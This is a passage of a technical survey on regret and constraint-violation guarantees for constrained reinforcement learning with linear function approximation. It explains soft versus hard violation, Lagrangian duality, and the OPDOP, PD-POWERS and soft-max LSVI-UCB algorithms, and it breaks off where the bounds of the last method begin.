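# Regret and violation guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning with function approximation

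## Constrained Markov decision processes, regret and violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It has to learn from experience which states its actions lead to. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity that the agent must keep within a limit. For example, a self-driving car should arrive soon and also stay on the road. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

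An agent that starts without knowing its environment will lose some reward while it learns, and it will usually break the constraint at times. Theoretical results give upper bounds on the total lost reward and the total constraint violation as functions of the number of attempts. When the states fit in a table, the best bounds are close to the limit of what any algorithm could achieve. Most environments of practical interest have far too many states for a table, so the agent must approximate by applying what it learned in some states to others it has never visited. Bounds for approximating agents require extra assumptions about the environment, and their usefulness depends on how plausible those assumptions are.

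### The episodic problem

The agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH steps. Every episode starts in the same state x₁. At step h, in state x, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r_h(x, a) and a utility g_h(x, a), both between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state x′ with probability P_h(x′ | x, a). It does not know these probabilities, and it sees rewards and utilities only for the state-action pairs it visits.

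A policy π assigns to each step and state a probability distribution over actions. Its value function V_{r,h}^π(x) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, given that the agent is in state x and follows π. The action-value function Q_{r,h}^π(x, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation connects them:

Q_{r,h}^π(x, a) = r_h(x, a) + E[ V_{r,h+1}^π(x′) ], with x′ drawn from P_h(· | x, a).

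Putting g in place of r gives the value functions for utility. Since the starting state is fixed, V_r(π) and V_g(π) can stand for the expected total reward and utility of a whole episode. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, state the learning problem in the form that most later work follows:

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ b.

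Other papers, such as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), set an upper limit on a cost. The two forms are interchangeable, because if c is a cost between 0 and 1 with limit b, then g = 1 − c is a utility with threshold H − b.

The constraint is on expected utility, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce individual episodes with very low utility, as long as other episodes make up for them on average. "Safe" in this literature therefore does not mean that nothing bad happens in any episode.

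The constraint also breaks the standard way of solving Markov decision processes. Without a constraint, one works backwards from the last step, picking the best action in each state, and some deterministic policy is optimal. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that neither need hold under a constraint. The best action in one state then depends on how much utility the policy collects elsewhere, and the optimal policy may have to randomise.

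### Regret and four standards of safety

Let π* be the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint, and π_k the policy that the agent plays in episode k. The regret is the reward lost against π*:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ].

If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, for example as √K, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Individual terms in the regret can be negative, because a policy that violates the constraint can earn more reward than any policy that satisfies it. A regret bound is therefore evidence of good learning in a CMDP only when accompanied by a bound on the violation.

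There are four standards in use for the safety side. Two of them add up the shortfalls, and they differ only in where they take the positive part [z]₊ = max(0, z):

Soft violation(K) = [ Σ_k (b − V_g(π_k)) ]₊

Hard violation(K) = Σ_k [ b − V_g(π_k) ]₊

If expected utility is 1 above the threshold in one episode and 1 below it in another, the shortfalls are −1 and +1. The soft violation is their sum, 0, while the hard violation counts only the positive shortfall and is 1. This gap becomes serious over a long run. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe that driving very carefully tomorrow does not make up for hitting a wall today. They describe an agent that alternates between an unsafe policy with high reward and an overcautious one with low reward. It can have zero regret and zero soft violation while being unsafe in every second episode.

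A hard violation bound limits how many episodes can miss the threshold by a given amount. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that if the hard violation is at most of order √K, then at most about √K/ε episodes can miss the threshold by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. A soft bound does not imply such a limit. Both measures are still in use. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a soft bound, then extends it to a hard one by changing the algorithm so that its running penalty accumulates only positive estimated violations.

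Episode-wise safety is stricter. It requires that, with high probability, V_g(π_k) ≥ b in every episode k of the run, which makes the hard violation zero. An agent with no prior information cannot guarantee this because it learns about a policy's utility only after playing it, so Ding and colleagues allow violations. Methods that achieve episode-wise safety typically start from a safe policy given to the agent.

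The fourth standard, the per-step constraint, limits the cost of every action the agent takes, so that c_h(x, a) ≤ τ. This keeps the total cost of an episode to at most Hτ, but limiting the total to Hτ does not keep the cost of each action within τ. For example, with ten steps and a limit of 5 on the total, an agent may take an action that costs 1, which a per-step limit of 0.5 would forbid. This standard also requires some prior knowledge, and Liu and colleagues cite work that assumes a known safe action in every state.

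### The price of the constraint

Most algorithms in this field turn the constrained problem into a sequence of unconstrained ones by putting a price on the constraint. The Lagrangian is

L(π, Y) = V_r(π) + Y (V_g(π) − b), with Y ≥ 0.

The dual variable Y is the value of one unit of expected utility, measured in units of reward. For a fixed Y, maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r + Yg, so the backward recursion works again. The alternative is linear programming over the probabilities with which a policy visits each state and action, but Müller and colleagues observe that such programs require a lot of computation when there are many states.

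D(Y) is the maximum of L(π, Y) over all policies. It is never smaller than the optimal constrained reward V_r(π*), because π* is one of those policies and its utility term is not negative. Strong duality means that the two are equal at the multiplier Y* that minimises D, so D(Y*) = V_r(π*). It holds even though V_r(π) is not a concave function of the policy, because V_r(π) is linear in the visiting probabilities. In a finite CMDP these probabilities form a convex set, so the problem can be written as a linear program.

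To keep the price finite, the theory needs the Slater condition: some policy π̄ beats the threshold by a margin ρ > 0, so that V_g(π̄) ≥ b + ρ. The bound on the price then follows in one line. By strong duality and the definition of D,

V_r(π*) = D(Y*) ≥ L(π̄, Y*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + Y*ρ,

and therefore

Y* ≤ ( V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) ) / ρ ≤ H/ρ.

Ding and colleagues state the first of these inequalities as a lemma. In problems without a last step, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. In both settings, the regret and violation bounds tend to include factors of 1/ρ, so they get worse as the margin ρ shrinks.

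Algorithms use the upper bound on Y* to cap the Lagrange multiplier at a value U strictly above Y*. Suppose a policy's reward gap plus U times its violation v is at most δ. Violating the constraint by v can gain at most Y*v in reward, so the reward gap is at least −Y*v. Therefore (U − Y*)v ≤ δ, and the violation is at most δ/(U − Y*). This bound gives no guarantee when U = Y*. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses this step with U set to twice the upper bound on Y*.

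A problem with one state, one step and two actions shows all of this at work. Action A gives reward 1 and utility 0, action B gives reward 0 and utility 1, and the threshold is b = 0.5. If the agent plays A with probability p, its expected reward is p and its expected utility is 1 − p. The constraint forces p ≤ 0.5, so the optimal policy mixes the two actions equally and earns 0.5. The Lagrangian is

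L = p + Y(1 − p − 0.5) = p(1 − Y) + Y/2.

For Y below 1, the maximum is at p = 1, so D(Y) = 1 − Y/2. For Y above 1, it is at p = 0, so D(Y) = Y/2. D is smallest at Y* = 1, where it equals the optimal reward, 0.5, as strong duality requires. The policy that always plays B has utility 1 and reward 0, so the Slater condition holds with ρ = 0.5. The resulting bound on Y* is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, which equals its actual value.

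For a fixed multiplier Y, the best action is A when Y is just below Y* = 1 and B when it is just above. At Y*, every mixture of the two is equally good, so no value of Y makes the equal mixture that solves the problem the unique best choice. Suppose an agent always plays the best action for the current Y and adds η(b − V_g(π)) to Y after each episode, with step size η = 0.01. Starting from Y = 0, it plays A for 200 episodes while Y climbs to 1, then switches back and forth between A and B. After 10,000 episodes, the soft violation is about 100 and the regret is about −100, but the hard violation is about 2,550 and keeps growing in proportion to K. The agent knew every reward and utility from the start, so the oscillation comes from the multiplier updates alone.

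Efroni and colleagues found the same divide in their analysis of tabular CMDPs. They proved hard violation bounds of order √K for their algorithms based on linear programming, but only soft bounds for those based on the Lagrangian. The 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues closed part of the gap with an algorithm that first trains on a known, strictly safe policy. The 2024 paper removed the need for that policy. It adds a reward for randomness and a quadratic term in the Lagrange multiplier to the Lagrangian, which gives the modified problem a single solution that the policies approach instead of oscillating. Both results are for tabular CMDPs. Function approximation makes the jump between A and B more troublesome, because small errors in the estimated values can flip the chosen action. Value-based methods often smooth the jump with soft-max policies, whose action probabilities change gradually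 with the estimates.

### Why tables do not scale

Write S for the number of states and A for the number of actions. Efroni and colleagues prove a hard violation bound that grows like √(S𝒩H⁴K), where 𝒩 is the largest number of next states that can follow any one state and action. Liu and colleagues come closer to the optimum. Their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy that is within ε of the best reward and breaks the constraint by at most ε. This matches the lower bound for problems without a constraint, so a constraint that may be broken slightly requires almost no extra episodes. If the final policy may not break the constraint, the number rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). The dependence on S is unavoidable for tabular problems, because every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(SAH³K), even without a constraint.

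An agent cannot lose more than H per episode, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below HK. The bound √(SAH³K) is below HK only when K exceeds SAH. A robot with 30 on-off sensors, four actions and episodes of 100 steps has about a billion states, which makes SAH about 430 billion. With fewer episodes than that, the bound holds even for an agent that has learned nothing. A camera image or a vector of joint angles has many more possible values than 30 on-off sensors, and with continuous states S is infinite.

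Since the lower bound holds for tabular problems in general, the only way out is to assume that the environment has some structure.

### Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs

Most of the theory uses one of two structural assumptions. Both rely on a feature map, a function the agent knows in advance that turns what it observes into a vector of d numbers, and both allow an unlimited number of states.

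In a linear MDP the features describe the current state and action, φ(x, a), and

P_h(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ_h(x′)⟩, r_h(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_{r,h}⟩, g_h(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_{g,h}⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The vectors θ are unknown, and so are the d measures over next states that make up μ_h. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, based their analysis on the version with reward alone. The definition is useful because of what it implies for values. Insert it into the Bellman equation and φ(x, a) factors out:

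Q_{r,h}^π(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_{r,h} + ∫ V_{r,h+1}^π(x′) dμ_h(x′)⟩.

So the action values of every policy are linear in the features, and the agent has to estimate only d numbers per step. It does not need to learn the dynamics in full, which would be infeasible because the measures μ_h can have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

In a linear mixture MDP, which some papers call a linear kernel MDP, the features also take in the next state, and the unknown part is a single vector of d numbers:

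P_h(x′ | x, a) = ⟨ψ(x, a, x′), θ_h⟩.

One can picture the true environment as a mixture of d known simulators in unknown proportions. Learning the dynamics is feasible because it only requires estimating θ_h, but ψ must already contain a good deal of information about how states follow one another.

Tabular problems belong to both classes, with d = SA for linear MDPs and d = S²A for linear mixtures, but neither class contains the other. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) gives an example for each direction. In the first, the features of each state and action are positive weights that sum to one, and these weights mix d arbitrary unknown distributions over next states. This is a linear MDP but not a linear mixture, because ψ would have to be fixed without knowing those distributions. In the second, let the state be a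 real number s and the action a nonzero real number a, and let the next state be Gaussian with mean s + i and standard deviation |a|, where i takes the values 1 to d with unknown probabilities. This is a linear mixture of d known densities, but none of them splits into a function of (s, a) times a function of s′, so the environment is not a linear MDP. A theorem for one class therefore does not automatically apply to the other, and algorithms that work in different classes cannot be ranked by their rates alone.

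Neither assumption is mild. Jin and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions on the features, the Bellman update maps every linear value function to a linear one for every policy only if the transitions are linear. If the true transition probabilities and rewards are within ζ of linear ones, their regret bound gains an extra term of order ζdH²K. This term grows in proportion to K, so a fixed modelling error adds a loss per episode to the bound that does not shrink as the number of episodes grows.

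### Optimism with linear regression

Jin and colleagues analyse LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), an algorithm for unconstrained problems whose components appear in nearly every constrained method for linear models. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and does three things at each step h.

It first fits a weight vector w_h by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. The inputs are the features of all the states and actions visited at step h so far. The target for each is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state that followed. It then adds an optimism bonus and cuts the result off at H:

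The estimated value of taking action a in state x at step h is Q_h(x, a) = min{ ⟨φ(x, a), w_h⟩ + β √( φ(x, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(x, a) ), H }, where Λ_h = λI + Σ φφᵀ and the sum runs over past visits. The square-root term is an exploration bonus, which is larger when past visits have covered the direction of φ(x, a) less. The minimum caps the estimate at H.

Finally, during the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q_h in each state it reaches.

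The square root in the bonus measures the agent's uncertainty about a direction in feature space. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples m in that direction, which makes the bonus β/√m. In the tabular case, the features only indicate which state and action occurred, so m is the number of visits plus λ. With general features, visiting one state also reduces the uncertainty about other states whose features point in a similar direction, which is how the method handles states it has never seen. The bonus is called elliptical because the feature vectors with equal uncertainty form an ellipsoid.

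With β of order dH, the estimates exceed the true optimal values with high probability, and the regret bound follows from that. In each episode the optimal value is at most the agent's own estimate, so the agent loses no more than the amount by which it overestimated the policy it played. That amount is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the path. A result from the theory of linear bandits, the elliptical potential lemma, bounds the sum of φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ over all episodes by about d, up to a logarithm: the agent can only be surprised so often in d dimensions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into at most √(dK) for the sum of the square roots at each step. Multiplying by β and by the H steps gives dH · H · √(dK), and hence

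Regret(K) = Õ(√(d³H⁴K)).

Jin and colleagues write the regret bound as Õ(√(d³H³T)), which does not depend on the number of states S. If ten features sufficed for the robot with 30 sensors, the bound would become informative after about d³H² = 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is still many episodes, but it is down from hundreds of billions. The running time grows as d²AHK², which does not depend on S either. Jin and colleagues present the algorithm as the first for linear MDPs with both polynomial running time and polynomial sample complexity that needs neither a simulator nor further assumptions.

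One factor of √d in β arises because the regression targets contain estimated values of next states, which the agent computed from the same data. The usual error bounds for regression therefore do not apply, and the proof must use a covering number to bound the error for every value function the algorithm could have produced. In linear mixture MDPs the problem does not arise in this form, because the agent can regress, for each past episode, the value function it had fixed before that episode began. A β of order √d·H is then enough and gives a regret of Õ(dH²√K). *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) improves this to Õ(dH^{3/2}√K) by giving noisier observations less weight in the regression, and proves that no algorithm can do better in that class except by logarithmic factors.

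For a constrained problem, the agent can run the same regression twice, once for reward and once for utility, and combine the two estimates using the current Lagrange multiplier Y. But it cannot keep the third step of LSVI-UCB, which plays a single greedy action in each state. In the problem with actions A and B, the only such policy that satisfies the constraint always plays B and earns no reward.

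## The OPDOP algorithm for linear mixture models

OPDOP (Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy Optimization) updates its policy gradually instead of choosing actions greedily as LSVI-UCB does. Ding and colleagues designed it for linear mixture CMDPs, and they believe it is the first online policy optimisation algorithm for CMDPs with function approximation that has proved bounds on both regret and violation. Earlier primal-dual methods called a separate reinforcement learning algorithm to find a near-optimal policy for each new value of the dual variable. OPDOP instead makes a single update after each episode, which takes little computation. It shifts the old policy slightly towards actions with high estimated value and adjusts the dual variable slightly.

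Rewards and utilities are linear in a second known feature map φ(x, a), which the model uses in addition to the transition features ψ. Each map has at most d features.

### One episode of OPDOP

The agent starts with a policy that picks all actions with equal probability, a price Y of 0 and value estimates of 0. At the start of episode k it mixes a little randomness into its last policy:

π̃_{k−1} = (1 − 1/K) π_{k−1} + (1/K) · uniform.

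It then reweights the actions in each state x:

π_k(a | x) ∝ π̃_{k−1}(a | x) · exp{ α [ Q̂_r^{k−1}(x, a) + Y_{k−1} Q̂_g^{k−1}(x, a) ] }.

The hats mark estimates, and the expression in square brackets is the composite Q-function. The updated policy exactly maximises the expected composite value minus 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π̃_{k−1}. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a small step size α keeps the new policy close to the old one. This kind of update is called mirror descent in optimisation theory.

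The agent plays π_k for one episode and updates the price:

Y_k = Y_{k−1} + η (b − V̂_g^{k−1}), cut off below at 0 and above at 2H/ρ.

The agent has to know the Slater margin ρ to set the upper limit on the dual variable. The dual update uses an optimistic estimate of utility, which overstates how safe the policy is. A shortfall therefore raises the dual variable only when it is larger than the overestimate caused by the bonus.

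The last task is to evaluate π_k. For any function V of the next state, define

ψ_V(x, a) = ∫ ψ(x, a, x′) V(x′) dx′.

In a linear mixture model the expected value of V at the next state is exactly ⟨ψ_V(x, a), θ_h⟩, so the agent can estimate θ_h by ridge regression. The inputs are the vectors ψ_V at the states and actions it visited, and the targets are the values V of the states that followed. A second regression on φ estimates the reward. Working backwards from the last step, the agent computes

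Q̂_{r,h} = estimated reward + estimated next value + one bonus for each regression,

and clips the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1. Both bonuses are elliptical, with β of order √d·H. The value V̂_{r,h} is the average of Q̂_{r,h} under π_k, where LSVI-UCB would take the maximum. The agent repeats the whole calculation for utility.

### The theorem and its step size

Assume the Slater condition, and let log A be at most of order d², up to logarithmic factors. With α = √(log A)/(H²√K) and η = 1/√K, Ding and colleagues obtain, with high probability,

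Regret(K) and Soft violation(K) both at most Õ(dH^{2.5}√T) = Õ(dH³√K).

The step size α given here differs from the one in the printed theorem. Both the 2020 preprint and the version that Ding, Wei and colleagues published in 2021 have H²K in the denominator, while the appendix lemma behind the theorem has H²√K. Only the lemma's value gives a useful bound, because the proof contains the term H log A/α. This term is H³√(K log A) with the lemma's value, but with the printed one it is H³K√(log A), which is larger than the maximum possible regret, HK.

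The printed value of α would also make the algorithm learn too slowly. While Y is 0, K updates can shift the log-odds between two actions by at most αKH = √(log A)/H. With four actions and 100 steps per episode, this is about 0.012, so if the constraint never binds, the agent would still act almost at random at the end of the run.

### How the proof works

The proof splits the regret at the agent's own estimate of the policy it plays:

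Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V_r(π*) − V̂_r^k ] + Σ_k [ V̂_r^k − V_r(π_k) ].

In LSVI-UCB the first sum is never positive, because the agent maximises an optimistic estimate. OPDOP does not maximise, so the first sum needs an argument of its own. The second sum measures how far the estimates overshoot. Both involve the one-step prediction error

ι_{r,h}^k(x, a) = r_h(x, a) + E[ V̂_{r,h+1}^k(x′) ] − Q̂_{r,h}^k(x, a).

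With high probability, this error lies between minus twice the sum of the two bonuses and zero. It is never positive because the bonuses bound the regression error.

Take the first sum. Comparing π* with the estimates step by step gives

V_r(π*) − V̂_r^k = Σ_h E_{π*}[ ⟨Q̂_{r,h}^k, π*_h − π_{k,h}⟩ + ι_{r,h}^k ],

where the inner product runs over actions. The errors ι can only lower the right-hand side, so an upper bound can ignore them. The same identity holds for utility. Multiply that one by Y_k, add the two, and the composite Q-function appears, which is what the exponential update works to increase. Let D_k be the KL divergence from π* to π_k, added up over the H steps and averaged over the states that π* visits. Each update then satisfies

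[ V_r(π*) − V̂_r^k ] + Y_k [ V_g(π*) − V̂_g^k ] ≤ (αH/2) · (largest composite value)² + (D_k − D_{k+1})/α,

plus small terms from the mixing. An episode in which π* would have done much better is thus an episode in which the policy moves closer to π*. Summed over episodes, the divergences cancel except for the first, which is at most H log A because the agent started from the uniform policy. The composite value never exceeds H(1 + 2H/ρ). With the correct α the total is

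Σ_k [ V_r(π*) − V̂_r^k ] + Σ_k Y_k [ V_g(π*) − V̂_g^k ] ≤ Õ( H³(1 + 1/ρ²)√K ).

Ding and colleagues describe the constants in their bounds as absolute, but the squared price cap brings in the factor 1/ρ².

This inequality couples regret and violation, so isolating the regret requires a lower bound on the utility sum. Squaring the dual update and summing over episodes gives one. Because Y² starts at 0 and cannot end below 0, and π* meets the constraint, the utility sum is at least −ηH²(K + 1)/2, which is of order −H²√K.

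For the second sum in the regret, the overshoot equals the sum of −ι along the visited path plus random deviations whose total is of order H^{3/2}√K. Each −ι is at most twice the bonuses, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the bonuses by order dH²√K, as in the unconstrained case.

Altogether the regret is of order

H³(1 + 1/ρ²)√K + dH²√K.

The first part comes from updating the policy and the dual variable, and the second from estimating the model. Ding and colleagues combine them into dH³√K and attribute the extra factor of H, compared with unconstrained results, to the constraint. Keeping the two parts separate gives a better bound when there are many features. If ρ is at least 1 and d exceeds H, the regret is of order dH²√K.

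The violation bound starts from the same coupled inequality. Apply the squaring argument to (Y_k − Y)² for a fixed price Y between 0 and 2H/ρ, and Y can take the place of the changing Y_k. Then add the prediction errors for reward and utility, so that true values replace the estimates. If the shortfalls add up to a positive number, choose Y = 2H/ρ. The result is

Regret(K) + (2H/ρ) · Soft violation(K) ≤ B, where B grows as √K.

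This alone does not limit the violation, because the regret may be a large negative number. Strong duality rules that out. Averaging the visiting probabilities of all K policies gives those of a single policy, whose reward gap and violation are the averages over the run. Because the dual variable is capped at 2H/ρ, which is above Y*, the usual argument then bounds the soft violation by B/(2H/ρ − Y*), which is at most ρB/H. Parts of the appendix set the cap at H/ρ instead, which could make the denominator zero.

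The last step applies to an average policy, so it gives no guarantee for single episodes. The problem with actions A and B shows how much violation in single episodes can cancel out in the average. Suppose the agent knows all the values and K is 10,000, so that α is about 0.0083 and η is 0.01. The probability of playing A climbs from 0.5 to nearly 0.9 while the dual variable rises, drops to a little over 0.1 once the dual variable is too high, and keeps oscillating with a period of about 1,500 episodes. The exponential update makes the switches between A and B gradual but doesn't stop them. The soft violation never gets much above 200. The hard violation reaches roughly 1,000, which is less than the greedy agent's 2,550 but still grows in proportion to K.

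The proof requires only that the evaluation step produce optimistic estimates and a small sum of bonuses, so other estimators can replace the regression. For tabular CMDPs, where d = S²A, Ding and colleagues use visit counts instead, which reduces the factor d in the bounds to S√A.

### The integral over next states

These bounds do not depend on the number of states, but the amount of computation can. Each regression input ψ_V is an integral over all possible next states, and the agent must compute one for reward and one for utility at each step of each episode. It must also compute them for every available action, since the policy update compares the values of all actions.

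The function inside the integral is also hard to compute. To evaluate V̂_{h+1} at a single state x′, the agent needs π_k(· | x′), which depends on the value estimates of all earlier episodes, and it needs further integrals for step h + 1. Ding and colleagues give a running time of O(d²AT) and memory of O((d² + A)H). They argue that the agent can recompute its policy recursively instead of storing it. But at a state the agent has never visited, the recursion needs the regression weights of every past episode, which their memory estimate does not include.

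When the number of states is modest, the integral is a sum that the agent can compute directly. The integral is also easy to compute when each feature is a product, ψ_i(x, a, x′) = μ_i(x, a) ν_i(x′). The agent then needs only d integrals per step, one of each ν_i against V̂, and multiplies them by μ_i(x, a) to get ψ_V for every state and action. Any model with this product form is also a linear MDP with features μ(x, a), so mixtures that are not linear MDPs, such as the Gaussian example with standard deviation |a|, cannot use this shortcut. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, rely on an oracle that returns the integrals, which their algorithm calls about HK times. They concede that without the oracle the running time may depend on the number of states.

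The remaining option is Monte Carlo integration. If each ψ_i(x, a, ·) is a probability density that the agent can sample from, the agent can draw n next states from it and average V̂ over them, with an error of order H/√n. This assumption amounts to having d working simulators. Ding and colleagues assume in the preprint that the sampling takes O(dT) time, but in the published version they assume only that it takes polynomial time.

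The proof assumes that the integrals are exact. If each one is off by e, the errors can add up to about eHK over the run. Keeping this total within order √K requires e to shrink as 1/√K, so the number of samples per integral, n, must grow roughly in proportion to K. Because the integrals are nested, drawing fresh samples at every step would take about n^H samples per evaluation. A fixed set of sample states avoids this growth, but it works only if the set represents the next states of every action well.

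### Rewards that change between episodes

OPDOP assumes that rewards and utilities stay the same across episodes. Ding and colleagues expected their framework to extend to adversarial rewards, which may change arbitrarily between episodes, but left the analysis to later work.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) allows rewards, utilities and transitions all to drift. Its algorithm restarts periodically to discard old data, and the paper compares it with the best policy for each episode. The algorithm requires as inputs the total change in the environment and either the constraint's change between restarts or a margin ρ by which some policy exceeds the threshold in every episode. The bounds grow as K^{3/4} times the cube root of the total change. They are therefore informative only if the total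 change grows more slowly than K^{3/4}, which excludes rewards that move by a fixed amount every episode.

Yu and colleagues remove only the limit on how much the rewards can change. An adversary picks any reward function before each episode, and the agent sees the whole function afterwards. This feedback, called full information, is more than OPDOP gets, since OPDOP receives only the rewards for the state-action pairs it visits. The utility function is fixed and known, and the transitions are unknown. They measure regret against the single policy that earns the most total reward over all K episodes while meeting the constraint.

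Strong duality no longer gives a violation bound when rewards change between episodes. If the reward is fixed, an agent can outperform π* only by violating the constraint, so a large negative regret is evidence of violation. But when rewards change, other safe policies can outperform the fixed π* in some episodes. Regret can then be negative and linear in K without any violation, so a bound on regret plus a multiple of violation still allows violation that is linear in K. One could instead compare the agent with the best safe policy for each episode, but the agent would need to know the rewards in advance to match it.

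Their algorithm, PD-POWERS, keeps the mixing and the exponential policy update and changes the price:

Y_k = [ (1 − αηH³) Y_{k−1} + η ( b − V̂_g^{k−1} − αH³ − 2H²/K ) ]₊.

The paper sets the step sizes to α = 1/(H²√K) and η = 1/(H√K), so αηH³ = 1/K. The dual variable therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/K in each episode, and the threshold is relaxed by about H/√K. The dual variable has no upper cap, and the agent does not need to know ρ.

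A drift argument replaces the cap on the dual variable Y_k. When Y_k is large, the policy update favours utility, and the Slater policy π̄ exceeds the utility threshold by at least ρ. Yu and colleagues use this to show that the change in Y²/2 from one episode to the next is at most −ρηY_k plus a constant and a difference of KL divergences from π̄. Once Y_k is well above H²/ρ, the negative term outweighs the others and Y_k falls, so it stays at Õ(H²/ρ). This argument requires the mixing, which only added small error terms in the proof for OPDOP. Without it, a policy could give almost no probability to an action that π̄ uses, and the divergence would be unbounded. Every shortfall in utility increases Y_k, so the bound on Y_k also limits the violation. Summing the dual update gives an estimated total shortfall of Õ(H³√K/ρ), without using duality.

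PD-POWERS also changes the regression. OPDOP treats every next-state value as equally noisy, with errors of up to H and so a variance of up to H² at each step. But the variance of an episode's total reward is at most H² and equals the expected sum of the variances from its H transitions, so the average variance per step is at most H. PD-POWERS estimates the variance of each observation with a second regression on squared values, then divides the observation's squared error by that estimate, which makes the bonuses smaller. It keeps the estimate at or above H²/d so that no single observation dominates the regression.

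The effects on regret are easiest to see term by term, with logarithms omitted:

| Source of regret | OPDOP | PD-POWERS | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and price updates | H³(1 + 1/ρ²)√K | H⁵√K/ρ² | The price can reach order H²/ρ instead of 2H/ρ, and the bound contains its square |
| Estimating the model | dH²√K | dH^{3/2}√K + √d·H²√K | Variance weighting removes √H; the second term comes from the floor H²/d |

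With enough features, the largest term is dH^{3/2}√K, which is the Õ(√(d²H³K)) bound that Yu and colleagues report for both regret and violation. For regret, it matches the lower bound for unconstrained linear mixture MDPs up to logarithms. It is smaller than the dH³√K of the OPDOP theorem by a factor of H^{3/2}, but only √H of that comes from the algorithm. The remaining factor of H disappears when the terms of OPDOP's own proof are kept separate, so Yu and colleagues list OPDOP at √(d²H⁴K) in their comparison. The new price update removes no factor of H. It allows adversarial rewards but increases the term that does not depend on d by a factor of up to H².

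The regret bound requires many features, with d at least of order H^{7/2}/ρ², and the theorem also requires K ≥ d³H³. For episodes of ten steps and a large margin of ρ = 5, these conditions require about 126 features and 2 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With fewer features the regret still grows as √K, but the term H⁵√K/ρ² dominates, and it is very large when the margin is small.

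Yu and colleagues also ran PD-POWERS 20 times on one simulated problem, with 2,000 episodes per run. It had lower regret and violation than a random policy, a version without variance weighting, and their earlier algorithm for linear MDPs with adversarial rewards. They bound soft violation and say that controlling hard violation with this approach is an open problem.

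## Value-based learning in linear MDPs with soft-max policies

In a linear MDP, the agent doesn't have to estimate the transition probabilities, so it can avoid the integrals over next states that make OPDOP computationally demanding. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to extend LSVI-UCB to constrained problems. Their algorithm is model-free, meaning it learns action values directly from observed transitions. To their knowledge, it is the first model-free method for CMDPs with function approximation that has sublinear bounds on regret and violation without a simulator.

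The algorithm is a small change to LSVI-UCB, but the proof is harder to adapt. A constrained agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of reward and utility but must estimate the two separately. If it chooses greedily, the covering argument in the LSVI-UCB proof fails.

### Two regressions and one policy

Before each episode k, the agent works backwards from the last step. At step h it runs two ridge regressions on the features of the state-action pairs it has visited at that step:

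w_r = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ φ(x_h, a_h) [ r_h + V̂_{r,h+1}(x_{h+1}) ]

w_g = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ φ(x_h, a_h) [ g_h + V̂_{g,h+1}(x_{h+1}) ]

The sums run over past episodes, and both regressions use the same matrix Λ_h. As in LSVI-UCB, the agent adds the elliptical bonus, with β of order dH, to each estimate and caps the result at H. This gives two optimistic Q-functions, Q̂_{r,h} and Q̂_{g,h}.

The agent then forms a soft-max policy from the composite Q-function,

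π_k(a | x) ∝ exp{ α [ Q̂_{r,h}(x, a) + Y_k Q̂_{g,h}(x, a) ] },

and averages Q̂_r and Q̂_g under this policy to get V̂_r and V̂_g for the step before. The number α is the inverse temperature. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the policy approaches the greedy one. After the episode the agent updates the dual variable by the same rule as OPDOP, with step size η and a cap of 2H/ρ.

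Unlike OPDOP's policy, this one depends only on the current estimates. The agent can act in a state it has never seen using Λ_h, Y_k and the two weight vectors, without storing a sequence of policies.

The regressions still take a lot of computation, because V̂_r and V̂_g change every episode and the agent has to re-evaluate them at all the next states it has recorded. Ghosh and colleagues give the running time as O(d²AT), which is the time for a single episode late in the run. The whole run takes K times as long, or O(d²AHK²), the same as LSVI-UCB.

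### The bounds

Assume a linear MDP and the Slater condition, and set

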